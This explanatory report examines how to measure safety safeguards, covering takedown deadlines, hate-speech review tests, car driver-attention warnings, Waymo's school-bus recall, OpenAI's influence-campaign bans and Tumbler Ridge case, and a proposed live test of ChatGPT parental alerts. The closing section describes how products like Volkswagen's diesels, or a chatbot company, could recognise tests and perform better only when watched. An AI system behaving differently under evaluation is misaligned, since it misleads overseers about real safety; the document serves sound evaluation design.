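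No published test under the Act appears to have timed actual removals, so the share of platforms that meet the 48-hour limit is unknown. The FTC suggests that platforms give each request a tracking number and send the victim updates, which would also record the delay. On the day the duty took effect, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* called on companies to include these requests in their transparency reports. Those reports would be most useful if they included how many requests each company rejected as invalid, since those requests never start the 48-hour period.

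Speed alone would be a poor measure of success, because a platform that deleted everything anyone reported would have a perfect record in a test like the one on X. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told Indicator that the short time limit, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries about false reports against sex workers, trans people and political speech. Testers can detect indiscriminate removal by also reporting lawful pictures and counting how many the platform removes.

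Even a fast and accurate process doesn't cover the time before a victim files a report. Li Qiwei, who led the X audit, thinks the Act may fix the platforms' failures. But Li points out in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) that victims still have to search for the pictures, report them, and start again when they appear on another site.

### Hate speech reports reviewed within 24 hours

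The European Union has timed platforms' responses for much longer. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code on illegal hate speech. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) recounts that they promised to review most reports within 24 hours and remove content that broke the rules. The European Commission added regular tests, in which outside organisations report posts and record what happens. The posts need not involve AI, but few other tests have measured several companies against the same deadline year after year.

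According to eucrim, a European law journal, 35 organisations sent 4,543 reports from 22 countries during a six-week test in 2021. The organisations followed an agreed method so that results from different years would be comparable.

| Round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| First, 2016 | 40% |
| Fourth | 89% |
| 2020 | 90.4% |
| 2021 | 81% |
| 2022 | 64.4% |

The first two figures come from ITPro's *European Commission says tech giants are more effectively examining illegal hate speech* and the others from the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022). The decline after 2020 shows why a test needs repeating even after a good result. New companies joining the code could have lowered the average, but that can't fully explain the 2022 result, because TikTok was the only company whose reviews got faster that year.

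These figures measure the time until review, so they don't show how quickly illegal posts were removed. In 2022, companies removed 63.6% of the content. If this percentage and the share reviewed within 24 hours refer to the same reports, companies could have both reviewed within 24 hours and removed between 28% and 63.6% of the content, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

In a separate exercise by the monitoring group digiQ, TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess ordinary users' reports but left nearly 80% of the content up, according to *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, published by the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH). TikTok therefore looks excellent if the test measures only how quickly it reviews reports, but poor if the test measures removal. Its low removal rate may not be typical, because INACH's *ME 2026*, which covers more than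 2,000 cases, found relatively high removal rates for users' reports on TikTok and Facebook, and much lower ones on YouTube and Instagram.

Results also depend on the reporting channel. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal content that digiQ reported through the channel for ordinary users. Across platforms, companies removed more than 85% of the illegal content that digiQ reported through channels for expert organisations. A test that used only the expert channels would have missed the delays that ordinary users face.

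The newest official results come from a six-week round in late 2025. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says the five platforms tested (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube) kept their promise to review at least half of the reports within 24 hours. The Commission advises against comparing these results with those of earlier rounds because the method has changed so much.

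Half is a low pass mark, since a company can reach it while leaving half the reports unread. All the platforms except X also considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because the reporter had used the wrong channel. Excluding such cases can change the result. Suppose a platform reviews 45 of 100 reports in time, and 20 of the others went to the wrong address. It fails with 45% if all the reports count, but passes with 56% if those 20 are excluded. Some exclusions are fair, but the organisers need to set the rules for them before the test begins.

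### Warnings to drivers who look away

Some cars can steer themselves within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, rates the safeguards meant to keep drivers attentive, using limits measured in seconds.

According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, the car should give two kinds of warning, such as a sound and a visual message, within 10 seconds of detecting that the driver isn't watching the road or isn't ready to steer. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind, such as a vibrating seat, or start an emergency slowdown. Cars.com explains that if the driver still doesn't respond, the slowdown should begin within 35 seconds.

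The sequence follows from the principle in IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* that the system must make sure the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. The warnings escalate so that a brief lapse triggers a reminder and a long one makes the car slow down. The time limits are a compromise. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 300 metres in 10 seconds and more than a kilometre in 35, so these limits are too long to protect a driver who looks away just as the traffic ahead stops. They are better suited to preventing long periods of inattention, and shorter limits would produce more warnings for drivers who had only glanced at a mirror.

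In the tests, a driver looked away on purpose and held a foam block in both hands. The March 2024 results cover 14 systems. Lexus Teammate gave its first warnings after 4 seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Two Ford systems and one from General Motors also met the limits for warnings. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* describes a Nissan system that gave two kinds of warning after about six seconds but added the third only after about 21, just over the limit. Another Nissan system and Tesla's Full Self-Driving did almost as well as the best four. The remaining seven didn't give two kinds of warning within 15 seconds.

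The testers started the clock when the driver stopped paying attention. This is stricter than starting it when the car detects the inattention, and better for this purpose. A car that monitors only the steering wheel would never detect that a driver with a hand on the wheel is reading a phone. A clock that started at detection would never start for this driver, so the car's measured response time could still be excellent. IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* therefore requires a car to monitor both gaze and hands for a good rating.

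Quick warnings did not guarantee a good overall rating. Autobody News' *IIHS Ratings Expose Driving Automation Flaws* reports that only Lexus Teammate earned an acceptable rating, while two systems were rated marginal and 11 poor. The Ford and General Motors systems met the limits for warnings, so they must have lost points elsewhere. Car makers can change these systems with software updates, so the 2024 ratings may not describe the cars now on the road.

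IIHS set the limits itself and applied them to every manufacturer, which makes the cars easy to compare. But the results show whether a car met the institute's standard, not whether its maker kept a promise. OpenAI's one-hour target has the opposite weakness, because the company that runs the safeguard also chose the deadline.

### Seconds, hours and days

A time limit has to fit the harm and leave enough time for the right decision.

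| Safeguard | Limit | Start | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to a driver | 10 seconds | The driver stops paying attention | Two kinds of warning begin |
| Alert to a parent | 1 hour | First mention of a crisis, in outside tests | The message arrives |
| Review of hate speech | 24 hours, for at least half of reports | A report | The platform reviews it |
| Removal of an intimate picture | 48 hours | A valid request | The picture and known identical copies are gone |

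Car warnings need time limits in seconds because a crash can happen at any moment, and a mistaken warning does the driver little harm. A 10-second limit for removing pictures would force platforms to delete whatever anyone reported, without checking the report. A two-day limit allows time to check but is too long to prevent the early views. If a picture gets 70% of all its views in the first two days, removing it 48 hours after it went up prevents at most 30% of its views. The limit is more useful against later harm, such as an employer finding the picture a year afterwards.

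When harm builds up like this, a single time limit can mislead. The same 25 copyright removals on X would score 0% with a 12-hour limit and 100% with a 48-hour limit, because the fastest took about 13 hours and the slowest about 25. Testers should publish the share of removals completed within each of several time limits.

A breakdown of delivery times is even more important for parental alerts, because some teenagers are in danger within minutes and others over weeks. If OpenAI published the share of alerts that arrive within ten minutes, an hour and a day of the first warning sign, parents could judge whether the service is fast enough for the emergency they fear most.

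## Company records and incidents

Testers choose which dangers to stage, so even a careful test can miss dangers that arise in real use. Companies publish figures from real use on the accounts they ban and the requests they block, which mostly count what their safeguards caught. Lawsuits, news reports and regulators' files describe incidents, mostly ones the safeguards missed. Neither source is enough on its own to calculate a protection rate, which requires the number caught and the number missed for the same danger over the same period.

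### The missing denominator

Suppose a chatbot's users have 100 dangerous conversations. The safeguard protects the user in 80 of them and fails in 20, and three of those failures reach the news. Combining the company's record of 80 interventions with the three failures in the news would give a success rate of 80 out of 83, or 96%, although the true rate is 80%. The other 17 failures are in neither record, perhaps because no harm followed or because nobody connected the harm with the chatbot.

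The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, including OpenAI's letter about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It has the same limitation, because an event can enter it only if someone notices that AI played a part and reports it.

A rising number of interventions is also hard to interpret. If the company catches 120 dangerous conversations the next month, its detector may have improved, but if the total has grown to 300, the rate has fallen to 40%. Anthropic's refusal figures for its classifiers on real traffic also leave out the harmful requests that got through.

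A low number of flags may just mean that a company did not monitor some of its training runs, since unmonitored runs produce no flags even when something goes wrong. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs when METR's testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

A company can estimate how many real cases its software missed by planting harmless test cases among them. If the software catches 40 of 50 planted conversations, its detection rate is about 80%, so the 80 real conversations it caught suggest a total of about 100. This estimate is accurate only if the planted cases are about as hard to detect as the real ones. If they are so obvious that the software catches 95% of them, the company will conclude that it missed about four real conversations instead of 20.

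In a random review, people read real conversations that the software did not flag, so nobody has to imitate a dangerous user. But dangerous conversations are rare. If the 20 missed ones are among a million others, a team that reads 10,000 at random has an 82% chance of finding none. By the rule of three, a review that finds none is compatible with up to 300 missed conversations, and therefore with a detection rate as low as 21%.

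Reviewers will find more of the dangerous conversations the detector missed if they concentrate on those that scored just below its threshold. If 20,000 conversations fall in that range and a random sample of 4,000 contains three dangerous ones, the whole range contains about 15. The company should treat this as a minimum for the total number missed, because the detector may give very low scores to some dangerous conversations.

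Random review works much better for decisions people make after the software flags a case, because there are far fewer cases to check. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts in a year for violent content without telling the police. A second team could re-examine 200 of them, chosen at random and mixed with some accounts that the company did refer, so that the team can't tell what the first reviewers decided. If the second team would have referred ten of the 200, it would probably refer about 50 of the full 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 90. The company would then know how often its reviewers disagree about the most serious cases, but not how many cases the software had missed.

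### Influence campaigns that OpenAI banned

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve long articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished under these names, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the fake journalists had been publishing for about 15 months when OpenAI exposed them. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments,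 which attracted few likes, views or replies.

A ban doesn't remove articles that have already been published. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites NBC News' count of at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on the British site Middle East Monitor, which has since taken down their author pages. One fake author's posts in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where anyone can post, were still up when NPR published its report.

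Whether the bans count as successes depends on what OpenAI promised. If it promised to ban accounts that run covert campaigns, it did so in both cases, but if it promised to stop fake journalists from publishing with ChatGPT's help, it acted too late for nearly 100 articles. An earlier safeguard also failed. OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from Russia, but the Russian operators used VPNs, which can hide a user's location.

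The two bans probably prevented different amounts of further harm. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago. Losing ChatGPT may therefore have set them back, at least until they found another model. The Russians depended less on ChatGPT. They had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and much of what it published was original work by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

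The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and Linvill thinks this shortcut helped get them caught. In one report, they described impersonating an education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to a news report about it. OpenAI found that the Russians had taken credit for some events they had nothing to do with.

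Operators who use ChatGPT only to correct their grammar leave much less evidence, so the banned campaigns are not a random sample. Their average reach or duration may be quite different from that of undetected campaigns. OpenAI also sees only part of each campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use several AI models.

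OpenAI had already announced other bans that year. In June, its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In August, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. Fortune (2026) found nothing published before October 2025 in archived copies of the institute's website, so the institute had been publishing for up to ten months before the announcement. The institute maintains that it is a legitimate think tank.

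Together, the announcements from June to October cover five groups of accounts, which could be most of the covert campaigns that used ChatGPT or a small fraction of them. If the announcements gave the dates of each campaign's first prompt, first flag and ban, readers could at least distinguish slow detection from slow action.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Like vaccine efficacy, this outcome measure gives the reduction in harm relative to a baseline.

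This has a big advantage over a count of interventions, because it measures harm directly and doesn't require knowing how many dangerous situations the cars faced. A crash counts whether the cause was a sensor, the software or a person giving remote advice. The figure isn't a protection efficiency rate, since it doesn't test a particular promise, and Waymo made the comparison itself. But it is relevant to a passenger who wants to know whether a Waymo is safer than an ordinary taxi.

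Failures that injure nobody don't affect the figure. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

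Rare injuries can also go unnoticed in an average. Suppose human drivers have 10,000 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 1,800, a reduction of 82%. If a new fault caused ten more crashes, all of which injured children getting off school buses, Waymo's total would rise to 1,810 and the reduction would still round to 82%.

Waymo cited another average when it announced a recall over school buses in December 2025. The company told Bloomberg, in *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. That figure has little bearing on whether the cars obey a school bus's signals. According to Waymo, none of the cases behind the recall involved a collision, so they would not have changed the average.

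### School buses after a declared fix

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped, then drove on while the signals were still active.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The company had designed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. A software release rolled out across the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then classified some cars as blocking the school bus, and they drove past it to get out of its way.

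| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it, and Waymo's monitoring picks this up | Signal and flag |
| October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation, and Waymo's engineers find the software fault | Review |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule | Decision |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected cars | Action |
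| December 1 | The Austin school district's 20th citation of the school year | Outcome |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, with the November update as the remedy | Formal declaration |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo passes a school bus in Austin | Outcome |
| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate | Outside review |

Waymo updated its last car eight weeks after the first known event, and more than five of those weeks passed before it decided to send out the fix. A temporary pause would have worked faster. The Austin Independent School District asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. NHTSA asked the company in an email whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the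 risk and refused.

The district and the company also disagreed about whether the problem was over. Five of the first 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began only that day and some cars may still have had the old software. The December 1 citation is stronger evidence, because Waymo had told the district on November 17 that it had fixed the issue, and by then every affected car had the update.

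#### A different failure in January

The violation on January 12 had another immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives the preliminary facts. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was picking up students and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

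The November update may have worked as Waymo intended in this encounter. The car had stopped and sent a sensible query, but a person answered it incorrectly. A test of the software alone could therefore have counted the encounter as a success. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

Waymo has also argued that its November update made its cars better than people at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The scene on January 12 gives this some support, because the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and five other vehicles passed the same bus. One scene can't establish a rate, however, and the district's question wasn't whether the cars are better than people. Cars that pass school buses half as often as people do would make the roads safer but still break a promise to remain stopped.

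#### Counting violations before and after the fix

Each record contains a different number of violations. Waymo's filing with NHTSA attributed 12 citations to the software fault, all between September 25 and November 14. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the Austin district had documented 19 violations by late November and 24 by mid-January. Atlanta schools recorded six. Waymo's number may be lower than Austin's partly because it includes only citations, and only those Waymo linked to this fault.

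Austin's count is especially useful because it doesn't depend on Waymo. Cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026). In a city without bus cameras, a violation might appear only in Waymo's data, or nowhere. The videos could also help check Waymo's own monitoring. If Waymo had independently found 15 of 20 violations that the cameras recorded, its monitoring would be catching about 75% of such events.

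In November 2026, NHTSA announced that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty software had been in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA opened its query. If there were 40 incidents in those two months and 60 in the following year, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 20 to five.

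Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real totals because NHTSA's filing marks them as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's figures allow only a rough comparison. If all of the first 19 violations came after the faulty software spread in mid-September, there were about two a week until late November. The next five came over about seven weeks that included the winter holidays, or roughly one per school week. The fix may have halved the rate, but with so few cases the drop could be due to chance.

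NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. A recall query is an investigation that can lead it to demand a new or wider recall. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation. The first known event, on September 22, led to no citation.

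The missing denominator is the number of times Waymo's cars met a school bus with its signals on. Waymo can best count these encounters because it owns the cars and monitors them in the field. It could publish violations per thousand encounters before and after each update, and footage from the bus cameras could be used to check its figures.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account is harder to assess, because the conversations are secret and the two sides disagree about the human review. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that victims' families, survivors, the government of British Columbia and the local school district had brought 41 lawsuits as of November 2026. All 41 concern the same attack, so together they are evidence of one possible failure.

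| Stage | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and flag | OpenAI's system flags the account for possible "furtherance of violent activities" | OpenAI |
| Review | OpenAI considers telling the police and decides that the case is below its threshold | OpenAI |
| Review | Two reviewers see a credible threat and recommend contacting the Canadian authorities | The plaintiffs |
| Action, June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and does not tell the police | Both sides |
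| Return | The attacker uses a second account, which OpenAI finds only after the shooting | OpenAI |
| Outcome, February 10, 2026 | The attacker kills eight people and injures about 25 | Canadian police |

The details of the flag come from the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), and the number of people injured comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

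The first account would look like a success in a company record because it ended in a ban, but it appears in an incident file as a warning that nobody passed on. The second account is the clearer failure by OpenAI's own standard, because the company's system for catching returning users missed it.

If the allegation about the two reviewers is true, the software detected the danger, at least some of the people recognised it, and the failure came between their recommendation and the company's decision. In that case, a more sensitive detector would not have helped. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante) also describes an internal debate in which some employees urged the company to alert the police. OpenAI says publicly that it concluded the threat didn't meet its threshold, which is compatible with such a debate.

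The lawsuits might settle this point, but OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, cites a California case that gives psychotherapists a duty to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the attacker. OpenAI's lawyers reply that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that the company had no duty to warn the police, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech.

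A ruling for OpenAI would not mean that its safeguards worked, because the judge could find that the company had no legal duty to call the police without deciding whether a call was justified. Giansante points out that no clear law requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, whereas banks must report suspected money laundering and health professionals must report some threats. AI companies therefore set their own thresholds for reporting.

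Outsiders may not see the evidence soon, because OpenAI's lawyers are trying to block the release of thousands of messages between the attacker and ChatGPT. The company is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents for a separate investigation, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until someone independent can read the messages, it is impossible to judge whether OpenAI applied its June 2025 threshold correctly.

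#### Changes to OpenAI's criteria

In the letter of February 26, 2026, O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. The company had also made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and time. O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automatic detector. Three months later, Giansante wrote that OpenAI had not yet provided its plan for meeting its commitments.

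The date the new criteria took effect could matter, because the attacker's first account would have met them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on them "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes had taken effect, and OpenAI did not answer. If it was before February 10, OpenAI had a second chance to notice the danger by applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. A company that lowers its threshold should routinely recheck old cases this way, since the people behind them may still be dangerous.

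More flexible criteria will also lead to more reports about people who would never have hurt anyone. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that companies should be open about how they make these decisions instead of referring more users to the police. The Tumbler Ridge case alone can't show how many referrals are too many. If OpenAI banned 1,000 accounts a year for violent content and one of those users went on to attack someone, reporting all of them would mean 999 reports about people who didn't. If reviewers could narrow the group to 20 that still included the attacker, the case for calling the police would be much stronger.

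O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". The published figures would be useful only if they included the accounts OpenAI banned for violence but did not refer, as well as those it referred. A blind second review of a random sample of the unreferred accounts would then give an estimate of how many of them the company should have reported.

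## How to run a live test

Company records mostly leave out the dangers that a safeguard missed. In a live test, testers use ordinary accounts on the public product and stage every episode themselves, so they know how many there were. OpenAI's alert to the parents of a teenager in acute distress is a good example of a safeguard to test this way because outsiders can see whether the message arrives.

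The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step outline for testing safeguards. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and decides whether all this is enough. The first step turns a company's policy into a testable requirement. The institute, a government body, wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence. It wrote the principles for misuse such as cyberattacks, but they suit a parental alert equally well.

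### The promise and the scripts

Testers first need to choose which wording to test. OpenAI's original promise to contact parents was firmer than the "may send" on its current help page. Further down that page, however, OpenAI writes that the linked parent "receives a safety notification" after detection and review. It is fair to test OpenAI against that description if the results include the full wording and its date.

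A qualifying episode could be a conversation in which a teenager with a parent-linked account shows acute distress and a risk of self-harm. Clinicians should decide which scripts meet this definition before anyone sees ChatGPT's replies.

| Script | Example | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | A teenager intends to harm themselves tonight | 140 | An alert before the deadline |
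| Mild | A teenager has felt low since a breakup but has no thoughts of self-harm | 60 | None promised |
| Harmless | A teenager asks for help with an essay on suicide in *Romeo and Juliet* | 100 | No alert |

An alert after a mild script is neither a success nor a false activation, so results from mild scripts belong in a separate row. They are still useful because if mild scripts led to alerts more often than severe ones, the detector would be ranking the cases in the wrong order.

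Each severe script also needs a harm deadline. Suppose a teenager writes at 8:00 in the evening that they will act when their parents go to bed at 10:00. If the clinicians allow 15 minutes for a parent to read the alert and reach the teenager, the deadline is 9:45. Other scripts might leave 20 minutes or two days. The mix of deadlines affects the score. OpenAI aims to send alerts within an hour, so it could meet that target every time and score zero if every deadline were 30 minutes, or miss it every time and score 100% if every deadline were two days.

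### How many episodes

The number of independent episodes needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin d, at 95% confidence, is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

For a rate near 90% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 episodes after rounding up. If the true rate is near 60%, the same precision requires 369 episodes, and 385 are enough for any rate. A test with 139 episodes is therefore large enough to confirm that a safeguard is good, but it will measure a mediocre one less precisely.

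Showing that a safeguard is bad takes far fewer episodes. If the first 12 severe episodes produce no alert, the true rate is at most 22%, at 95% confidence, and the testers can stop. They should write this stopping rule into the plan beforehand, so nobody can accuse them of stopping when the results suited them.

Repeating the same few scripts adds little information. Suppose the testers write ten severe scripts and run each one 14 times, and outcomes for the same script have a correlation of 0.5. The 140 episodes then contain about as much information as 19 independent ones, so the margin of error is about 14 points instead of 5. At that correlation, ten scripts can't provide more information than 20 independent episodes, even if the testers run each one a thousand times.

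Running 105 scripts twice each would give the same precision as running 140 different scripts once each, but would take 70 more conversations. The scripts have to differ in substance, such as the teenager's age and problem, how openly the teenager writes and how long they take to reach the point. If a language model writes 14 paraphrases of one story, the detector may treat them all alike.

Accounts can create the same problem. OpenAI allows one parent to link with several teenagers, which would save work, but an alert about one teenager might affect how reviewers treat the next. Using a separate parent account for each teenager avoids this, but 300 scripts would then require 600 accounts, which would be hard to open without OpenAI noticing. A small covert test can expose a bad safeguard, but estimating precisely how well a good one works will probably require the company's cooperation.

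### Running and scoring the test

Testers should link each pair of accounts at least a day before the script begins, because alerts don't start immediately and OpenAI warns that changes to settings can take time. The Youth AI Safety Institute suspected that alerts depend on an account's history. Testers could check this by giving a random half of the accounts two weeks of ordinary use, such as homework questions, and leaving the other half new.

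Testers should also randomise the order and timing of the scripts. Human reviewers may be slower at night or on Sundays, and a team that runs all its severe scripts on weekday mornings would miss this.

For each episode, the testers record when they send each message and when ChatGPT answers. They measure the alert's delay from the first message that the clinicians consider acute to the moment the alert reaches the parent. Testers should record emails, text messages and push notifications separately. They should watch every account for a week, including those that received harmless scripts, because one alert in an earlier test took three days.

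Blind scoring prevents expectations from influencing the results. The people who watch the parents' phones and inboxes shouldn't know which script each teenager followed. They save every message from OpenAI, and two scorers who also don't know the script decide whether each message is a self-harm alert. The messages need checking because parents also receive one if a teenager unlinks the account or if OpenAI bans the teenager over violent conversations. The rules for excluding episodes should be set before the test starts, and should allow exclusion for problems such as a flat phone battery but not for a surprising result.

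The test might produce these invented results:

| Stage | Severe episodes left | Rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The promise applies | 140 | |
| Alerts are on | 133 | 95% (coverage) |
| An alert arrives | 112 | 84% (detection and action together) |
| The alert arrives before the deadline | 84 | 75% (timeliness) |

The protection efficiency rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 68%. OpenAI's software might have mistaken the seven accounts without alerts for adult accounts. OpenAI removes parental controls when it identifies a user as 18 or older, so such a mistake would switch off the alerts without anyone in the family choosing to.

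To measure detection separately from action, the testers could give OpenAI the list of accounts after the test and ask which ones its software had flagged. If it had flagged 126 of the 133, the detection rate would be 95%, compared with an action rate of 89%. The company would then gain more by examining its reviewers' decisions than by retraining the detector.

Suppose five of the 100 harmless scripts also led to alerts. The false activation rate is 5%, with an interval from 2% to 11%. These false alarms don't break a promise, because OpenAI warned that it might sometimes raise an alarm without real danger and said it preferred that to staying silent. The 5% rate also doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, since the testers chose harmless scripts that look alarming. The figure still belongs beside the protection rate. For filters against biological weapons, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard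 for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* likewise recommends that companies report false alarms on harmless prompts along with safeguard performance.

### Harmless planted triggers

A full test is too expensive to repeat every week, and parents can't run one at home. Antivirus users had a similar problem, because testing the software with a real virus could damage the computer. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares this to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

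EICAR, a European antivirus institute, and a group of researchers called CARO created a harmless file that antivirus vendors have agreed their programs should treat as a virus. It has 68 ordinary characters. According to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), these were chosen so that a helpdesk worker could read them out over the phone and the customer could type them into a text file. If the antivirus program reacts, it is running.

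OpenAI could offer parents something similar. A teenager would type an agreed phrase, and the parent would receive a message marked as a test. The test would reveal a broken link between the accounts, a wrong phone number or an email that went to spam. If the phrase also went through the reviewers' queue, the test would show how long the queue was.

It wouldn't show that ChatGPT recognises a teenager in danger. AMTSO makes the same point about the antivirus test file, which shows only that a program is installed and "awake", not that it can detect a real virus. Some people still used the file to compare products, even though a product could pass by looking only for the file's 68 characters.

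A planted trigger can also be used to disguise a real threat. One piece of malware began with the 68-character EICAR test string, and many antivirus products reported it as the harmless test file. In 2003, EICAR tightened the definition of the test file so that only blank characters may follow the string, up to a total length of 128 characters. A test phrase for parental alerts would need the same rule. Otherwise a teenager could put the phrase in front of every message, and reviewers might dismiss a real crisis as a test.

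AI companies have already used such triggers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build apps on Claude, used to include a string that triggers a refusal, so developers could check that their app responded properly without writing a dangerous request. The November 2026 version no longer includes the string. In it, Anthropic warns that refusals arrive as successful responses, so a developer who monitors only error messages won't see them. Anthropic also recommends having another Claude model retry refused requests, so a tester who sees an answer may not know that the first model refused. Testers therefore need to test the finished app to see what the user receives.

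### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that performed well only when tested. Their software recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. The regulators' test was careful, but its conditions were fixed and public, so the software could detect them.

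A chatbot company has many more ways to detect a test than a car does. It might recognise testers by their internet addresses, by a burst of new accounts or by wording from an earlier published test. It could then review those accounts faster without anyone outside noticing. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this with its parental alerts, but a good test should make it difficult.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to order a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's use of a model during an evaluation. The UK institute decided early on to keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

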